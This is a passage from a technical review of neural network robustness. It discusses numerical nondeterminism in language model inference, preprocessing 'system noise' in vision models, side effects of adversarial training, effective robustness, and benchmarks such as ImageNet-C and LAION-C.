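*SysNoise* found that numerical precision had little effect on the accuracy of language models. It tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights on four tasks, and using 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by at most 0.48 points. But those tasks only require choosing between options or producing a single word. A small numerical difference has many more chances to change a long answer.

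Computers store numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of questions processed together (the batch size) can change the order of the additions. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 12 combinations of these settings. Each model always chose its most probable next token, or piece of text, so its answers should have been the same under every combination. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 is less precise.

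| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning. In one example, the two most probable tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so a rounding error was enough to change which one the model chose, and all the text after it could then differ. The two Qwen models have essentially the same architecture, and so do the two Llama models, so training and answer length must explain the difference within each pair.

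With only 30 problems, one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points, which exaggerates the effect. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the first model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) argues that overall accuracy can hide similar variation in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage step by step, so it compares results item by item. The same criticism applies to ImageNet-S and *SysNoise*, since two resize methods can give equal accuracy even when many predictions change from right to wrong and as many others change from wrong to right.

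Architecture matters in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares one with a dense model of the same active size, which has no router. The experiment changed the last bit of rounding during training and compared the effect on the resulting model with the effect of a new random seed. In 32-bit training, the dense model barely changed, while the mixture-of-experts model changed 80% as much as with a new seed. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks, and this alters later training. In 16-bit training, the dense model also changed, 58% as much as with a new seed. According to the paper's full title, the resulting model is different but not worse. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) recommends keeping the router in 32-bit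 precision even when most of the model uses less.

Larger gaps between software packages probably have other causes. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on school-level maths problems with five programs for running language models, but 73.3% with a sixth, Ollama. A 10-point gap on short answers is more likely to come from a difference in configuration, such as compressed weights or another prompt format, than from accumulated rounding. Hardware made less difference in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). Qwen3-14B averaged 61.7% on hard science questions with one type of GPU and 60.1% with a mixture of types, a gap that chance could explain.

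### Vision-language models and image detectors

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, add another possible mismatch. In many of them, the size of the image determines the number of tiles or visual tokens, so changing the height or width by one pixel can switch the model to another configuration. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) separates the effect of the changed image from that of the changed configuration by running both images under both configurations. ImageNet-S lacks this kind of control for DALI, where decoding and resizing probably changed together.

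*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tested how ten vision-language models respond to padding and changes of resolution. The original size of an image had little effect on whether correct answers stayed correct. In seven of the ten models, wrong answers were more likely to change on small images than on large ones. The exceptions included Qwen3-VL-2B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The models also differ in training, so the differences between them may not be due to architecture.

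One detector tested in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) uses a ready-made classifier to compare images. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so 0.5 is chance. On fakes from the image generator BigGAN, keeping images at their original size instead of resizing them to 512 pixels lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.61 with AlexNet and from 0.91 to 0.53 with VGG-16, so VGG-16 scored higher than AlexNet only when images were resized.

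### Robustness problem or pipeline fault?

Nobody chooses system noise to cause errors, and developers can often control it, unlike snow or blur. If the wrong resize method lowers a classifier's accuracy by 4.5 points, switching to the right one fully restores it without retraining. Choosing another architecture or accepting the drawbacks of adversarial training would make little sense in that case.

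*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tests a model that measures fetal heads in ultrasound images on scans from a cheap handheld probe. When the software stretched images to fit the input size, the average error was 49.45 mm, and the model under-measured every head. Keeping the images' proportions and padding the edges reduced the average error to 16.59 mm without retraining. Even with the best preprocessing, the error was 6.9 times as large as on hospital images, so the remaining problem came from something else, such as the probe itself. Testing robustness before correcting the software would have mixed up the two causes.

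Numerical differences can also be reduced or eliminated, with some loss of efficiency. Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights in 16 bits but computing in 32, which kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different types of GPU. It also cites an earlier method that removes the effect of batch size on a single type of GPU but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%.

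Developers can't always correct the software, however. Some chips have fixed decoders or pooling rules, manufacturers may not disclose how their post-processing works, and an app may have to run on thousands of phone models. In these cases, system noise is a robustness problem, and an architecture without stride-2 max pooling has an advantage. Mixed training also takes little extra effort and guards against differences in resizing. Adapting the network while it is in use seems to be a poor substitute. *SysNoise* tested TENT, which adjusts a network to make its predictions on new images more confident. When the resize method changed, ResNet-50 lost an average of 4.67 points of accuracy with TENT, compared with 0.75 without it.

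## Do the findings carry over to other disturbances, tasks and training data?

A network that resists one kind of noise often fails against another, and much apparent robustness to natural noise reflects higher accuracy on clean images. Findings about ImageNet classifiers hold only partly for object detection and segmentation. For networks trained on web images, older and newer corruption sets give similar rankings, but the older sets show smaller differences between networks.

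### Side effects of adversarial training

Adversarial training greatly increases robustness to attack, so it is a good test of whether robustness carries over to other disturbances. Tang and colleagues call it "universally effective" for transformers and MLP-Mixers against adversarial, natural and system noise. In CNNs, they found that it helped against attacks and made answers on ImageNet-P more stable, but lowered clean accuracy and robustness to corruptions and system noise.

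Much of their evidence comes from a milder version, in which half of each batch is clean images and the other half is adversarial versions of the same images. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy on ImageNet-S, so lower is better.

| Network, recipe and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-C | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard, normal | 66.7% | 3.9% | 18.5 | 30.0 | 0.65 |
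| ViT-B/16, standard, half adversarial | 70.0% | 5.0% | 20.7 | 42.3 | 0.39 |
| Mixer-B/16, standard, normal | 62.6% | 2.7% | 17.6 | 26.6 | 0.62 |
| Mixer-B/16, standard, half adversarial | 68.3% | 3.9% | 19.8 | 38.4 | 0.41 |
| ViT-B/16, tuned, normal | 75.1% | 6.5% | 20.9 | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| ViT-B/16, tuned, half adversarial | 74.7% | 6.6% | 19.5 | 48.5 | 0.38 |

With the standard recipe, the defence improves every score, including clean accuracy, which rises by 3.3 and 5.7 points. Because clean accuracy rises too, the defence is probably making up for a weak recipe, with the adversarial images acting as augmentation. The tuned recipe supports this explanation, because it raises the ViT's ImageNet-C score to 41.5 without any adversarial images.

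Adding adversarial images to the tuned recipe still gains 7 points on ImageNet-C, so the benefit there doesn't depend entirely on a weak baseline. But clean accuracy and the ImageNet-O score fall slightly, and ImageNet-A barely changes, so calling the method "universally effective" is too strong. Tang and colleagues also used a budget of 16/255 with the standard recipe but only 0.5/255 with the tuned one, and a larger budget might have caused bigger drops in the tuned network's scores. When they trained the tuned network on adversarial images alone, it failed to converge.

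Liu and colleagues tested more architectures, using only adversarial images with a budget of 4/255. Across their ten natural test sets, ViT-B's average rose from 35.8 to 39.1, but Swin-S's fell from 45.8 to 40.6 and ResNet-50's from 34.1 to 30.2. Swin is also a transformer, so Tang and colleagues' claim does not hold for transformers in general.

The table shows a clear pattern that these averages obscure. It gives the change in score, in points, on the seven sets that differ from ordinary ImageNet images.

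| Test set | ViT-B | Swin-S | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | +17.9 | +7.6 | +5.5 | +4.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +12.0 | +5.1 | +5.4 | −1.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | +11.3 | +4.3 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-C | +2.3 | −8.0 | −14.4 | −8.0 |
| ObjectNet | −0.5 | −9.4 | −9.8 | −8.8 |
| ImageNet-V (unusual viewpoints) | −3.9 | −8.5 | −8.4 | −5.0 |
| ImageNet-A | −2.5 | −22.4 | −24.4 | +2.5 |

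Adversarial training mostly helps with changes of style and harms performance on the other sets. Liu and colleagues think this is because it makes networks rely more on shape than on texture, and shapes survive in a drawing. To test this, they filtered fine detail out of images and measured how much detail each network needed to classify an image correctly. The adversarially trained networks relied less on fine detail. But relying on shape did not help with unusual viewpoints or unusual examples of an object. ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-A means little because that set was built from images ResNet-50 had misclassified.

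ViT-B gains the most from adversarial training, but it also started well behind Swin-S and ConvNeXt-B. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples work as augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. If so, other ways of improving ViT-B's training should bring similar gains, and pre-training with MAE does. The MAE version, which used no adversarial images or extra data, scores 49.8% on ImageNet-R and 36.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.7% and 35.7% for the adversarially trained version. On ImageNet-C, the MAE version is 12.8 points ahead.

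#### Effects on system noise

Adversarial training often makes CNNs more sensitive to changes in software. In *SysNoise*, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and RegNetX-3.2G lost more accuracy than the standard versions under about 80% of the types of mismatch tested, including decoding and resizing. The same paper reports that adversarial training reduced the standard deviation of a ResNet-50's accuracy from 1.07 to 0.42, while lowering its clean accuracy by 19.2 points. Both results could be true if every alternative to the original software lowers accuracy by about the same amount, because the loss can then be large even though accuracy hardly differs between the alternatives.

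Methods designed for natural noise don't reliably help with system noise. *SysNoise* tested AugMix and two other augmentation methods on ResNet-50, alone and in combination. These methods reduced the accuracy loss from a different decoder or pooling rule, but not from different resizing or lower numerical precision.

### Is natural robustness more than clean accuracy?

Accurate networks tend to do better on every test set, so two kinds of robustness can appear related only because both increase with clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to separate robustness from clean accuracy and applies it to 204 ImageNet models.

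They took the 78 models trained on ImageNet without any method for improving robustness, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

Converting each accuracy $p$ to the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, makes the curve a straight line. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point of accuracy is harder to gain.

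Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose that in ordinary models the shift halves the odds of a correct answer (this rule is invented for the example). Model A's clean odds are 4 to 1, so the prediction is 2 to 1, or 66.7%. Model B's are 9 to 1, so the prediction is 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The effective robustness of each is then

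$$\rho(A) = 75 - 66.7 = 8.3, \qquad \rho(B) = 76 - 81.8 = -5.8.$$

B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but A is more robust than its clean accuracy would predict.

Among the standard models, differences in clean accuracy explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 95% of it on ObjectNet. These models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and Taori and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture added little robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong relationships in satellite and wildlife photographs, across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for images of tissue samples.

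#### What this means for architecture rankings

RobustART's ranking on natural noise partly repeats its ranking on clean images. ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101 rank first and second on both clean images and ImageNet-C. ViT-B/16 does worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which also seems to be mostly because its clean accuracy is lower. MobileNetV3, a CNN whose clean accuracy (69.2%) is closer to the ViT's (66.7%), scores 30.2 on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the ViT's 30.0.

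Clean accuracy doesn't explain everything, however. If two networks have the same clean accuracy, the curve predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, so any gap between them is a gap in effective robustness. Two pairs of normally trained networks from Liu and colleagues allow this comparison:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 23.3 | 17.9% |
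| ViT-B | 75.8% | 34.3 | 13.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 50.5 | 25.3% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 45.1 | 24.7% |

ViT-B is 11 points ahead of ResNet-50 on synthetic corruptions but 4.7 points behind on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Liu and colleagues describe scores on both sets as highly consistent with clean accuracy, which is broadly true across all their models, but the exceptions are large enough to reverse the order of two architectures. In both pairs, the gap is larger on the synthetic corruptions, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy predicts scores on some of these corruptions less well. The training recipes also differ within these pairs, so the gaps reflect both architecture and training.

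Effective robustness also gives a fairer test of whether one kind of robustness predicts another. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2, which leaves little for anything else to predict, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural test sets.

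Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2 points.

#### How effective robustness can mislead

A method can raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy, since the curve then predicts less. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a network:

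$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

The two measures give opposite results for adversarial training. In one video test, a classifier must be right on all of about 20 neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without adversarial training.

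The ImageNet-C results in ARES-Bench show the same problem. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 looks robust for its clean accuracy, because it scores 15.3 while a normally trained VGG-13 with slightly higher clean accuracy scores 6.0. But the normally trained ResNet-50 scores 23.3, so a user choosing between the two versions of ResNet-50 would do better on these corruptions with the normally trained one.

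Accuracy on ImageNet-A also doesn't follow a single line as clean accuracy rises. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points there. This steep slope probably contributed to the losses of more than 20 points on ImageNet-A when Liu and colleagues adversarially trained Swin and ConvNeXt.

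### Object detection and segmentation

Object detectors and segmentation networks usually contain a classification network, called the backbone, which extracts features for the layers that draw boxes or label pixels. A robust classifier might therefore be a good starting point for these tasks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests this with 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors.

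For segmentation, the score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area that either covers, and then averages over the classes. Detectors receive a mean average precision. To summarise robustness to corruptions, the benchmark takes the worst result at a given severity. If $S_c(f)$ is model $f$'s score on corruption $c$ at severity 3, then

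$$\mathrm{GAM}_3(f) = \min_c S_c(f),$$

where GAM stands for "generalization ability measure". A similar score takes the worst result over several attacks.

These are the main findings:

- **Segmentation.** Models with transformer backbones were clearly more robust to corruptions than those with CNN backbones. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, nearly all models failed completely. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, models with better clean scores were also more robust.
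- **Detection.** Better clean scores went with better robustness to corruptions, but not with robustness to attack. Transformer backbones had a small advantage overall, but ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, handled corruptions about as well.
- **Size.** Larger models were only moderately more robust in either task. Mask2Former withstood attacks better than InternImage, a much larger segmentation model.

The detection result agrees with the evidence from classification, where transformers beat ResNets but not ConvNeXt on natural noise. The segmentation result looks more favourable to transformers, but the benchmark appears to count InternImage as one. InternImage, the most robust segmentation model on corruptions, is a modern CNN built from deformable convolutions, whose filters can adjust which parts of the image they sample.

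The backbone matters for a detector's robustness. DINO and DDQ-DETR, two transformer-based detectors, handled corruptions relatively well with a Swin-L backbone and very poorly with a ResNet-50. But Swin-L is much larger than ResNet-50, and the ready-made models had been trained differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of architecture alone.

The worst-case score makes detectors hard to compare. Most of them failed almost completely on a few realistic corruptions, such as fog and motion blur that account for scene depth, so their minimum scores are all very low even though they did reasonably well on most others. The finding that detectors' robustness to attacks is unrelated to their robustness to corruptions is therefore weak. The attacks were also general-purpose, and attacks designed for detectors might have changed the ranking.

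In segmentation, scores on synthetic corruptions strongly predicted scores on real driving scenes in adverse conditions, which seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' results. Synthetic fog and snow resemble real bad weather more than they resemble a new collection of ordinary photographs, which may explain part of the difference. The type of comparison probably matters too. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy before computing their correlation. If the segmentation comparison used raw scores, some of the relationship would arise because better models do better on both sets.

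### Networks trained on web-scale data

Networks trained on web images have probably seen ImageNet-C's corruptions already, which is why Li and colleagues built LAION-C, their set of artificial distortions.

The set has 131,040 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Each of the six distortions has five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
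- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture with short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other images.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

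To check that LAION-C was less familiar than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP network to compare each with LAION images. The statistical distance from the LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

#### Results by model family

The table shows some of the results. The last column leaves out geometric shapes and stickers, for reasons explained below.

| Network | Main pre-training data | Clean ImageNet accuracy | All six distortions | Four distortions |
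|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L (transformer) | 38 million images | 90.1% | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 88.6% | 57.3% | 63.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION, 2 billion images | 88.6% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.5% | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION, 2 billion images | 87.6% | 42.3% | 45.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion images | 85.4% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
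| EfficientNet-B3 | None beyond ImageNet | 82.3% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | None beyond ImageNet | 77.3% | 19.2% | 22.8% |

The paper's results for geometric shapes and stickers are inconsistent. In its main table, ViT-H/14 scores 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers. In a more detailed table, the same network's accuracies at each distortion strength average 12.3% and 45.4%, respectively. Using these averages would lower ViT-H's overall score to 52.0%, below ConvNeXt-XXL's instead of above it. The two networks are almost equal on the other four distortions and on clean images.

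Which network does better still depends on the distortion. ViT-H leads ConvNeXt-XXL by 10.8 points on the luminance checkerboard but trails it by 7.8 points on mosaics. Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention and patch input may help transformers handle light and dark regions separately. Results from the smaller networks give little support for this, as ViT-B/32 scores 54.0% on the checkerboard and ConvNeXt-B scores 54.2%, although the ViT's larger patches may put it at a disadvantage.

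Pre-training on more images did not always produce a more robust network. ViT-B/32 learned from far more images than ViT-B/16 and has nearly the same clean accuracy, but it scores 15.2 points lower on the four distortions. The two networks also differ in patch size and training method, and either could explain the gap. EVA02-L does best of all with only 38 million images, but it learned partly by reproducing the features of a CLIP model, so it benefited indirectly from web data.

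Among the networks trained only on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 is 14.6 points ahead of ResNet-50 on unfamiliar noise, although its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points higher. Architecture and training recipe can therefore greatly affect robustness to such noise even when clean accuracy is similar.

#### Does ImageNet-C still work?

ImageNet-C is still useful for ranking strong models, but it can't show whether they handle unfamiliar corruptions. Li and colleagues compared how 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C ranked on that set and on LAION-C. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66, which means that, if there were no ties, about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both sets. A large difference between models on ImageNet-C is therefore likely to hold on LAION-C, but a small one may not.

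To find out whether low LAION-C scores come from unfamiliar distortions or from lost information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images had kept most of the information, but the network had not learned to use it. On the strongest mosaics, it reached only 47.7% even after fine-tuning, which suggests the images had lost much of the information.

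High scores can also be misleading. The strongest stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues think some networks classify the image from the visible background. For example, a network might classify an image as a boat because it shows water. That would raise its score on this test but wouldn't help it identify a boat on land.

The large gains from fine-tuning also show that LAION-C could easily stop being a useful test of robustness. A network trained on its six distortions would score well without necessarily being more robust to new ones, so Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on the dataset.
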